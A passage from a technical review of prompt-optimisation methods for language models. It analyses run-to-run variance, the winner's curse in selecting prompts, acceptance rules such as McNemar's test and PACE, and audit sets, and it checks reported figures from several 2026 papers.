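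Singhal and colleagues also report 84.5% ± 5.7% for TextGrad on 148 difficult instruction-following tasks. Here the ± is a 95% confidence interval that reflects the limited number of tasks, not the variation between repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues found smaller spreads with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over three runs per task, GEPA's standard deviation ranged from 0.5 to 2.4 points, and that of their own optimiser, ESPO, from 0.4 to 1.6. They give GEPA's average over the seven tasks as 70.74% ± 1.81%, but the 1.81 is the mean of the seven standard deviations. If the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation of the overall average would be only about 0.7.

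Some of these averages are also impossible if every test had 500 items. The average of three scores would then have to be a multiple of one fifteenth of a percentage point, but ten of the twelve averages for GEPA and ESPO on the tasks with right or wrong answers don't fit. GEPA's 68.72% for classifying tweets, for example, falls between the possible values of 68.67% and 68.73%. Either some tests had a different number of items or the figures contain errors, so the spreads are best treated as approximate.

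Runs can end far apart even without scoring noise. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop that improves computer programs instead of prompts and scores them with a fixed calculation. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B made 512 successive changes per run, with ten runs on each of three geometry problems. The runs reliably did well at packing 26 circles. On the other two problems, which involve arranging points, several runs got stuck at low scores.

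Xing and colleagues suggest that each problem has one especially good type of algorithm, which the model proposes often for some problems and rarely for others. A run that starts with a weaker type may spend its whole budget refining it. This explanation fits their case studies, but they didn't test it directly. They also note that the paper on FunSearch, an earlier program-search system, reported success in only 4 of 140 runs, while papers on many later systems report only the best result.

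Other experiments found little variation. Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, tested MIPROv2 and SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser that compares successful and failed attempts and adds rules to the prompt. The task was to judge whether tables supported claims, using Qwen3-32B. Over three seeds, accuracy and F1 varied by less than 2% in most settings. The seeds affected important parts of the search, because they changed which writing strategies and selection examples the optimisers drew. ProTeGi's 12 runs also varied little, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points.

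Variation of this size isn't always small compared with the improvement, even though it is small compared with a score of 85%. In the main experiment with the same model and step-by-step reasoning, MIPROv2 raised accuracy by 2.4 points on two test sets and 1.2 on a third, and lowered it by 1.1 on the fourth. A shift of 2 points could erase or double most of these gains. However, Du and colleagues found that F1 improved consistently across seeds on three of the four test sets.

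Three runs can also miss occasional failures. If one run in five goes badly wrong, three runs have a 51% chance of including no failures. With ten runs, that chance falls to 11%.

### Does combining components make runs less predictable?

Singh argues that an optimiser's components interact in ways that raise both its average performance and its variation, so that testing them separately can't predict the result of combining them. MAGE adds three components to GEPA: a memory of earlier prompts, a selection rule that considers length and safety as well as accuracy, and an evaluator that adjusts itself during the run. The experiments used GPT-4o Mini at temperature 0 on difficult maths problems, with 30 for training and 50 for testing. Each run had three rounds. According to the paper, each version had five runs, except the one with five candidates, which had three.

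| Version | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, without optimisation | 62.4% | 2.7 |
| GEPA | 34.0% | 7.0 |
| Memory only | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Selection rule only, three candidates per round | 39.3% | 4.7 |
| Selection rule only, five candidates per round | 55.6% | 17.5 |
| Adjusting evaluator only | 35.5% | 2.8 |
| All three additions | 46.4% | 7.3 |

On average, every version in the table made the prompt worse. The standard deviations therefore partly measure how much the damage varied between runs, and may not apply to optimisers that improve the prompt. The first row comes from testing the same prompt repeatedly on the same questions, so its standard deviation of 2.7 points is evaluation noise. This noise is almost as large as the whole spread for the version with the adjusting evaluator.

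The most striking result is that the spread across runs increased from 4.7 to 17.5 points when the number of candidates rose from three to five. Accuracy also rose by 16.3 points, but this is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the gain, so it could be due to chance. The paper gives the gain as 21.6 points, which is the difference from GEPA, not from three candidates. The evidence for a change in spread is stronger. If the true spreads were equal and the results followed a bell curve, a ratio this large would appear in about 2% of such comparisons.

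But the reported averages don't match the stated numbers of runs. Each score on 50 questions is a multiple of 2%, so an average of five runs is a multiple of 0.4 and an average of three is a multiple of two thirds. The 39.3% fits three runs but not five, while the 55.6% fits five but not three. If the paper swapped the two run counts, the 2% becomes about 7%. The experiment is a reason to test the effect of more candidates over many more runs, but it doesn't establish that more candidates make results less stable.

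The claim that variation is "non-additive" depends on a mistake. Singh adds the standard deviations of GEPA and the version with the adjusting evaluator, 7.0 and 2.8, to get a prediction of 9.8 points for the full system, and contrasts this with the observed 7.3. For independent sources of variation, the variances add, not the standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{7.0^2+2.8^2}\approx 7.5$$

The correct sum almost matches the observed value, but this isn't good evidence for independence. The version with the adjusting evaluator already contains the GEPA loop, so the sum counts that loop twice. Also, with five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation of 7.3 points is about 4 to 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish between the two predictions.

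Singh also concludes that the effect disappears when the model already does well and has little room to improve. Singh compares a starting accuracy of about 33% for GPT-4o Mini with about 70% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the 33% was measured on the training problems. On the test problems, GPT-4o Mini started at 62.4%, much closer to Llama's accuracy. The Llama experiment also used the main experiment's settings, with three candidates per round, so it didn't repeat the change from three to five that had produced the largest effect.

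### When the spread seems large or small

The best-supported conclusion is that the spread depends strongly on the task. In the ten-run experiments by Singhal and colleagues, which used the same models and settings across tasks, TextGrad's standard deviation was about five times as large on some tasks as on others, and GEPA's was about twelve times as large. The spread measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the spread on another, even with the same optimiser.

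Results vary little when nearly every run reaches the maximum score, as in object counting. They can also vary little when scores are far below the maximum. On translation errors, TextGrad averaged 71.5% with a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. Perhaps all its runs found the same modest improvements and missed the same larger ones. Low variation therefore doesn't show that the runs found the best prompt.

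Small amounts of data may increase the spread between runs, but the evidence is mixed. Hu and Tang's runs had a standard deviation of about 8 points with 16 selection examples and a small model. Singh's experiment with GEPA had 30 training examples and a standard deviation of 7 points. But Liu and colleagues found spreads below 2.5 points with 30 selection examples and a much stronger model. These experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the data, the model or the task caused the differences in spread.

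The largest spreads may come from tasks where one instruction greatly improves accuracy and only some runs find it. This is a conjecture for prompts, though the stuck runs in program search are consistent with it. Researchers could test it by checking whether the runs' accuracies fall into separate groups instead of a bell curve, and whether the prompts in the higher group share an instruction that the others lack. For example, half the runs might score 60% and the other half 80%, with none near the average of 70%.

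## How noisy scores decide which prompt is kept

Repeated runs give different results partly because they keep different rewrites. When the selection set is small, chance differences in score can be larger than the real differences between prompts. Selecting by score also favours prompts that scored well by luck, so the recorded scores overstate how much the prompt has improved.

### The noise in a score and in a comparison

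Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a prompt with true accuracy $a$, each score has variance $a(1-a)$, so the mean of $n$ independent scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$.

To compare two prompts on the same items, subtract the incumbent's mark from the new prompt's. The difference $d$ is 1 where only the new prompt succeeds, −1 where only the incumbent does, and 0 everywhere else. Its average is the true gain $\Delta$. Its square is 1 on the items where the results differ, so the average of the square is $q$, the share of such items. The variance of one difference is therefore

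$$\operatorname{Var}(d)=\mathbb E[d^2]-(\mathbb E[d])^2=q-\Delta^2$$

and the measured gain over $n$ items has variance $(q-\Delta^2)/n$.

Suppose the new prompt succeeds where the incumbent fails on 11% of items, and the reverse happens on 9%. The new prompt is then 2 points better, but in a sample of 50 selection examples the two prompts' results differ on only about ten, and the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. The better prompt scores higher about 56% of the time, ties 12% of the time and scores lower the other 32%. Testing each prompt on its own 50 examples would raise the standard error to about 8 points at 80% accuracy.

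In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance per item was between about 0.03 and 0.2. That gives a standard error of 4 to 11 points with 16 items, and 1 to 3 points with 256.

Two tests of the same prompt can also give different results. If the executor samples its answers and has a chance $p$ of getting an item right, the two tests differ on that item with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is a half when $p$ is a half. Some of the disagreement between two prompts' results therefore comes from sampling alone.

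### Differences between prompts and differences between answers

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate these sources of variation. They use reinforcement learning, not written criticism, to train a model that writes system prompts, but they too have to tell good prompts from bad ones by their scores. Suppose $N$ prompts each answer $K$ questions $M$ times. The variance that the $N$ measured scores show on average is

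$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{KM}}_{\text{among answers}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{among prompts}}$$

Here $p_n$ is prompt $n$'s true accuracy on those questions, $\bar p$ is its average over all prompts, and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over every pair of prompt and question. More answers shrink the first term, leaving the second, which is the real difference that an optimiser needs to detect.

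Gao and colleagues estimated both terms for a small Qwen model, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers to each question. On training questions for IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, scores varied more between prompts than between repeated answers. On AIME 2024, the reverse was true. This makes sense because a system prompt can easily remind a model to check every formatting rule, but no general advice will reliably help it solve a competition problem that it gets right only on some attempts. Both their own optimisation method and GEPA then improved results on IFBench but not on AIME.

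Suppose each prompt is scored on 30 questions, with one answer per question and an even chance that each answer is right. Chance alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, only about 5% of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between prompts. With 16 answers per question, that share rises to over 40%, but scoring each prompt then takes 480 answers.

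Adding questions also reduced the variance among prompts, because different prompts do better on different questions and these differences partly cancel out. On AIME the variance among prompts fell faster than the variance among answers. On IFBench the ratio of prompt variance to answer variance stayed constant, as it would if a prompt's effects on different questions were unrelated. Gao and colleagues conclude instead that a prompt that helps with one IFBench question tends to help with others. Their formula doesn't support this, because if prompts helped all questions alike, the variance among prompts would stay the same as questions were added, and the ratio would grow. IFBench's advantage seems to be that a prompt has large effects on individual questions.

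One remedy is to train on only the questions that best separate the candidate prompts, two by default. Training on two AIME 2024 questions produced a system prompt that also did better on other reasoning tests, so this method can help find good prompts. It is riskier for choosing the final one, because two questions can separate prompts sharply for reasons peculiar to them, and the user needs a prompt that works on the other questions too.

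### Why the best of several scores is too high

A loop that tests several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest score favours both good prompts and prompts that scored well by chance. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even though each score was an unbiased estimate before the comparison. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

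Suppose four new prompts are equally good. The comparison with the incumbent has a variance of 0.15 per item, and half of that, 0.075, is specific to each candidate. With 16 items, the specific error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.075/16}$, or 6.8 points. The largest of four independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the candidates' average score by about 7 points through luck alone. With 256 items, this lead is 1.8 points.

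The other half of the variance is common to all four candidates, because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same items. It does not affect which candidate ranks first, but it can decide whether that candidate beats the incumbent. If all five prompts are equally good, the incumbent scores highest only a fifth of the time, so the loop replaces it in 80% of rounds, ignoring ties, whatever the size of the selection set. A larger set only reduces the average false gain reported for these replacements, from about 10 points with 16 items to 2.5 with 256.

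Hu and Tang extend this to candidates that really differ. They write the measured gain of candidate $k$ as

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ the shared error and $\eta_k$ the candidate's own error. The model assumes that the true gains follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, that both kinds of error follow bell curves around zero, that all these quantities are independent, and that the selection set is fresh. If $e_\eta$ is the standard deviation of a candidate's own error, the share of the winner's lead over the other candidates that is real is

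$$h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}$$

and the winner's gain over the incumbent is too high by an average of $(1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$. The factor $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

Scoring candidates on fewer items makes the winner's lead look larger but selects a worse prompt on average. If the true gains of the candidates in the example had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate would be 8.7 points with 16 items, but only 3.0 points of that would be real. With 256 items, the lead would be 5.4 points, of which 4.9 would be real.

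The formula describes the top candidate before the loop decides whether to keep it. That decision adds more bias when most candidates are worse than the incumbent. A single candidate that is really one standard error worse still scores higher than the incumbent 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high.

Most candidates made the prompt worse. Hu and Tang scored every candidate in a set of runs on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt. When they picked winners using 16 items, between 1 and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the model and task. The statistical model's predictions of this share were off by 0.064 on average, and by 0.034 when it used the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve.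 The bell curve fits less well because a few rewrites made the prompt much worse.

The predictions also held on average in ordinary loops, though only for prompts accepted in the first round. With 16 items, those prompts' gains were overstated by 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. The predictions were much less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77, a set of messages from bank customers, gains were overstated by 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, but this figure is based on four accepted prompts.

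### Whole runs with small and large selection sets

Hu and Tang then planned a larger study and wrote down its hypotheses before the first run. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own prompts for 20 rounds. The failures the models read came from a separate pool of 256 examples, so changing the selection set changed only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs per setting, in points. "Excess" is the final prompt's selection score minus its held-out accuracy.

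| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

When prompts were scored on 16 items, their final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This reduction was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). In the 16-item loops on Banking77, scores rose by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

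A larger selection set also led to better prompts on TREC, but not clearly on GSM8K. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K, and accurate scores can't help much if the loop rarely produces a better prompt.

For the 1.5B model on TREC, the larger set reduced the standard deviation between runs from about 8 points to 2, so noisy selection was probably a major cause of the variation there. The 7B model's standard deviation between runs on the same task was about 2 points with either set.

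### What happens when a loop reuses its selection set

Most loops score every round on the same examples. Hu and Tang suggest that this has the unexpected benefit of protecting the loop from some bad rewrites. A prompt that scored well by luck keeps its high score, and later candidates have to beat that score without necessarily being as lucky. This effect, which they call lock-in, may also exclude good rewrites.

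Several results fit this account. With 16 items, the measured gains of prompts accepted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, while the fresh-set model predicts 9.7. In the runs with full held-out scores, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share with a positive held-out gain fell only to 16%. But most of those late gains were below 1.8 points, the standard error of the held-out test, so the loop may have missed very little improvement.

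Drawing new selection examples each round removes the advantage of a current prompt that scored well by luck. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the loop accepted twice as many prompts, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. They ran each version only three times, and the loops with fresh examples also had fewer valid candidates per round. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that fresh examples will solve the problem.

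Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of a search overfitting its selection set in *SPLICE*. SPLICE is an optimiser that edits a prompt section by section and can lock some sections. On SST-5, a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews, one set of runs raised the average selection score from 54.0% to 59.9%, while test accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 56.3%. The selection score therefore overstated the gain by 5.8 points. The final prompt's selection score is only 3.6 points above its test accuracy, but this gap understates the problem because the starting prompt scored 2.2 points lower on the selection set than on the test set.

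SPLICE stores each prompt's score and never drops its top-scoring prompt, so its best recorded score can only rise or stay level. The same is true of any loop that does both. The curve of selection scores can therefore rise even if no prompt gets better.

Mathematical guarantees don't help much at this scale. For prompts fixed in advance, a standard bound says that the chance of any of $J$ scores being wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

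$$2J\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 500 selection examples and 95% confidence, this bound allows an error of 6.1 points for one prompt and 10.3 for the 1,001 prompts that a SPLICE run might test. But it assumes the prompts are fixed in advance, whereas a loop uses earlier scores to choose which prompts to rewrite, so luck influences which candidates exist. Acharya and colleagues get a valid bound by counting every prompt the search could have reached, but it allows errors of more than 24 points, which is larger than any improvement they report over another method.

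### Reported and real gains in GEPA and MIPROv2

The Qwen2.5 loops used old, small models and mostly started from one-sentence prompts. Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, in their own loop and in GEPA and MIPROv2, where the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table compares the gain in points on the selection set ("reported") with the gain on 600 held-out items ("real"). Each row averages five runs, or eight for the loop.

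| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, competent prompt | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, competent prompt | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one sentence | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
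| GEPA, strong prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, strong prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's reported gain of 38.8 points on TREC was about twice the real one. The final prompt's score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting prompt had by chance scored about 5.5 points too low on the same small sets. The results from a strong starting prompt are more worrying for a developer who already has a decent one. In that case, GEPA with 16 items reported a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but almost none of it was real.

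These results concern the selection scores that a user sees after a run. They don't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which they measured on separate test sets.

A larger selection set made GEPA's reported results far more accurate but didn't clearly improve its prompts. In the comparison that started from one-sentence prompts, each run had the same budget of 1,000 scored answers. With 256 items, GEPA used most of that budget on scoring and made only a tenth as many rewrites as with the smaller set. MIPROv2 writes its candidate prompts before the search, so it had the same candidates with either set. Its real gain on TREC was 5.6 points higher with 256 items, and the larger set gave better results in all five pairs of runs. On a fixed budget, more accurate scoring leaves less room for search, and which matters more depends on the optimiser.

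### Rules for accepting a new prompt

Greedy acceptance keeps the top candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Stricter rules require more evidence.

McNemar's test counts only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each such item would be equally likely to favour either one. Five wins and no losses would then happen by chance 3% of the time, which is within the usual 5% limit, but four wins and no losses would not be. With 16 items and disagreement on a fifth of them, the prompts differ on only about three items on average, so a new prompt can rarely pass the test.

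ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, turns the comparison into a betting game. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new prompt at every item where the results differ:

$$E\leftarrow\begin{cases}1.5\,E&\text{if only the new prompt is right}\\0.5\,E&\text{if only the incumbent is right}\end{cases}$$

The program accepts the new prompt as soon as $E$ reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new prompt is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore check after every item and stop early without raising the risk of a false acceptance, whereas repeated McNemar tests would raise it.

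The 5% limit applies to each candidate, so a run that tests 100 useless prompts could still accept about five. The limit also assumes fresh items and a candidate chosen beforehand. Picking the best of four and then testing it on the same items breaks both conditions.

PACE did well in its own experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and 40 selection examples. In one experiment, ZayxShawn added a harmful instruction to the prompt so that removing it would bring a large gain. Greedy loops found this improvement but also made other changes, and 30 to 42% of all their changes brought no gain on 120 separate questions. PACE accepted only the one real improvement, and an ordinary paired test did just as well.

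In another experiment, the executor sampled its answers and no large improvement was available. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, averaged over only three runs. A rule that rejected every change would also have done very well here. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it could add about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, even though it accepted some bad changes.

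Select-then-confirm divides the selection set in half. The program picks the candidate that scores best on one half and accepts it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other. The winner's curse doesn't inflate the confirming score, at least in the first round, but scores on each half are noisier than scores on the whole set.

A Bayesian rule uses what earlier runs have shown about typical rewrites. It estimates each candidate's true gain from its score and those typical effects, and accepts the best one if the estimate is positive. In the simple case of independent errors, the measured gain has to exceed

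$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $e$ is the standard error of the measured gain. Suppose that the average rewrite loses 5 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the variance per item is 0.15. A candidate then needs a measured gain of about 19 points with 16 items, but only 1.2 with 256. Greedy acceptance is the right rule only if the average rewrite does neither good nor harm.

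Hu and Tang tested the rules on single decisions with fresh selection items, then tested most of the rules in whole runs with reused sets. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy, in points. The last column averages over the four settings of the planned study.

| Rule | One decision, 16 items | One decision, 128 items | Whole run, 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 | +7.2 |
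| McNemar at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 | +2.0 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 | not in this study |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 | +5.6 |
| Bayesian, with earlier runs as a guide | +0.28 | +0.66 | +5.0 |

With 16 items, a single greedy decision did harm on average. All the stricter rules avoided this, mainly by accepting fewer new prompts. Greedy acceptance took a new prompt in 44% of decisions, and the Bayesian rule did so in 8%. The prompts the Bayesian rule accepted were harmful 59% of the time, about as often as those accepted greedily, so the rule was not much better at selecting good prompts.

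Over whole runs, none of the tested rules beat greedy acceptance. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points behind it, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind. One reason is that the most valuable rewrites come early in a run, when a one-sentence prompt is easy to improve, and a strict rule rejects some of them. On TREC, McNemar's test scored 7.4 points lower than greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points lower with the 7B model.

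Lock-in may be another reason. In the whole runs with 16 items, greedy loops accepted a new prompt in only 69 of 640 rounds (11%), compared with 44% in the single decisions. The comparison is rough because the candidates differed, but greedy loops seem to accept fewer candidates once the incumbent has a lucky score, which leaves less harm for a more cautious rule to prevent. The Bayesian rule also depends on a good guess about typical rewrites, and it did worst on GSM8K, where that guess came from a single earlier run.

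The evidence for strict rules is therefore weaker than ZayxShawn's experiments suggest. Strict rules make most sense when the starting prompt is already good and a bad change would do a lot of harm, and less sense when the prompt is poor and the selection set is tiny, because then almost no change can pass.

### Measuring the gain after selection

An acceptance rule changes which prompt the loop keeps. To measure how good that prompt is, Hu and Tang used a small held-out "audit set". After 19 rounds, they scored only the starting prompt and the current one on 64 audit items. This took 128 answers, a tenth as many as the loop had used to score its candidates.

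In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. The error was 10.7 points with 16 audit items and 4.4 with 128. An alternative that needs no audit items reduces each winner's lead by the model's estimate of the share due to luck. It removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

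An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain was 6.2. The paired formula predicts about the same error, since $\sqrt{0.2/64}$ is 5.6 points. A 64-item audit can show that an apparent gain of 25 points isn't real, but confirming a real gain of 3 points takes several hundred items. The audit also works only once, because a developer who repeats the optimisation until the audit score looks good is using the audit set for selection.

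The same problem can arise on a test set. Researchers often try several optimisers with several seeds and report the best final prompt, so the reported test score is also the highest of several noisy scores. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, calculate how large the best gain would be by chance if none of $N$ prompts were really better than the starting prompt. They redraw the test examples at random 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt. In each draw, they subtract each prompt's original gain from its gain on the redrawn examples, so that only noise remains, and record the largest result. The chance baseline is the average of these largest results.

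The measure was accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as comments that mention a particular identity. Harmful and harmless comments counted equally.

| Task | Prompts | Best gain | Chance baseline | Chance of a gain this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 74% |
| MultiNLI (contradictions between sentences) | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 13% |

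On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than luck alone would give on average. The MultiNLI result is probably real. Luck has a larger effect when only the worst group is measured, because each group has fewer examples and which group is worst can change. On all three tasks, the gain expected from luck was about three times as large for worst-group accuracy as for accuracy on the whole test.

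A change in which group is worst can also hide a real gain. In the test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst language, by a significant 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the reported gain was only 2.4 points. The baseline is a little strict when the pool contains poor prompts, because the calculation treats each of them as a possible winner.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a correction for the score itself. It starts after the search, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of examples. SIREN splits the pool in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other half to score the prompts, then averages the weighted scores. Resampling gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in both the weights and the scores.

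The experiments used eleven open models on maths and law questions. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same pool gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, averaged by task and optimiser. SIREN's results were within 0.2 points of the reference. But the reference uses SIREN's own weights, which are only slightly higher for better prompts. With the default setting, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 30%. SIREN's result is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, while most developers will deploy the top prompt.

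Zhang and colleagues also used a simpler method for comparison, which is closer to what a developer needs. It picks the single best prompt on one half of the data, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten splits. Its results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those from choosing and scoring on the same data, and this gap is a better guide to how much luck had added. The rest of the 1.0 to 3.1 points reflects the top prompt's real advantage over a near-average of the shortlist. However, always picking one winner makes the confidence interval less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for SIREN's smoother weights.

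Neither method can estimate what another run of the optimiser would produce, because the shortlist comes from a completed search and its confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of evaluation examples.

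## Methods that try to make the loop steadier

Stricter acceptance rules change only the last step of the loop. Other methods change which earlier prompt the optimiser model works from, which answers the evaluator criticises, or what counts as a good score.

### Momentum from earlier prompts

TextGrad's own momentum adds recent prompts to the text that the optimiser model reads. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, use the past differently. Their program stores every prompt with a running average of its selection scores and can return to any of them, so the optimiser model's input doesn't have to hold the whole history. In the simpler "promptwise" version, a round goes like this:

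1. Shortlist: the program adds a random number to each stored prompt's average score and takes the five highest totals.
2. Test: the executor answers the same 50 randomly drawn selection examples under each of the five prompts, and the program updates their averages.
3. Rewrite: the optimiser model rewrites whichever prompt did best on those 50 examples.

The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution. Adding them to the prompts' average scores and taking the top five is equivalent to drawing five prompts without replacement, with the chance of each draw proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a prompt's average score. How strongly this favours good prompts depends on the scale used for accuracy. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, as it does in the paper's proofs, a prompt at 0.86 is only 1.06 times as likely to be drawn first as one at 0.80. The shortlist is then almost random, and the final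 choice depends almost entirely on the test on 50 examples. If accuracy runs from 0 to 100, the better prompt is about 400 times as likely to be drawn first.

In the "blockwise" version, the optimiser model writes the new prompt 50 tokens at a time, and the program picks one of the five shortlisted prompts at random as the basis for each piece. The pieces don't always join cleanly, and one finished prompt contains the word "criticalfor".

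Both versions need about 250 extra answers per round (five prompts times 50 examples). A run that goes through 100 training examples twice, five at a time, has 40 rounds, so it needs about 10,000 extra answers.

### Whether momentum reduces the spread

Ding and colleagues wanted TextGrad to use more training data. On algebra problems from the MATH dataset, putting all the training examples into one criticism helped only up to about 50 examples, after which accuracy fell, even though the text still fitted within the model's length limit. With groups of five or ten, the loop could use all 350 examples, but its progress was erratic. With groups of five, the prompt after round 56 scored over 20 points higher on the selection set than the prompt after round 24.

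Using momentum and groups of five gave higher average test accuracy than TextGrad across a wide range of training-set sizes. Ding and colleagues also report that the variance fell. The largest drop, 0.37%, came with 300 examples. If this figure refers to the standard deviation, that is about a third of a percentage point.

Their main comparison covers six tasks, with five runs per method. GPT-4o Mini answered the questions, and GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and prompts. The table gives average test accuracy and the standard deviation between runs. In this comparison, TextGrad used every rewrite as the starting point for the next round, and all three methods returned the prompt with the best selection score.

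| Task | TextGrad | Promptwise momentum | Blockwise momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 81.92 ± 1.53 | 83.36 ± 2.02 | 85.44 ± 0.78 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 91.35 ± 0.30 | 91.96 ± 1.01 | 92.64 ± 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 93.15 ± 0.55 | 94.04 ± 0.24 | 93.98 ± 0.20 |
| MATH | 84.67 ± 0.58 | 86.78 ± 0.68 | 86.45 ± 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 49.46 ± 0.87 | 50.53 ± 1.02 | 50.66 ± 1.93 |
| IFBench | 37.20 ± 0.76 | 38.02 ± 0.28 | 38.35 ± 0.32 |

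Promptwise momentum had a larger spread than TextGrad on four of the six tasks. Blockwise momentum seems to do better, but its reported spread on MATH is doubtful. An appendix gives the same average with a standard deviation of 0.86, and since $0.86/\sqrt5=0.38$, the 0.38 in the table is probably a standard error. If so, blockwise momentum also varied more than TextGrad on MATH.

With two Gemini 2.5 models, both versions had a smaller spread than TextGrad on five of the six tasks. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own, because with five runs on each side, one standard deviation has to be about three times the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The evidence for a higher average is stronger, since both versions beat TextGrad on all six tasks with both pairs of models, though on a much larger budget.

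Sampling looks steadier than TextGrad's own momentum. Ding and colleagues tested both on MATH with windows of 3, 5, 9, 12 and 40 prompts, and sampling had the smaller spread every time. With a window of five, the standard deviation was 1.15 points for TextGrad's momentum and 0.68 for promptwise sampling. But TextGrad without any momentum was about as steady as sampling on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.58.

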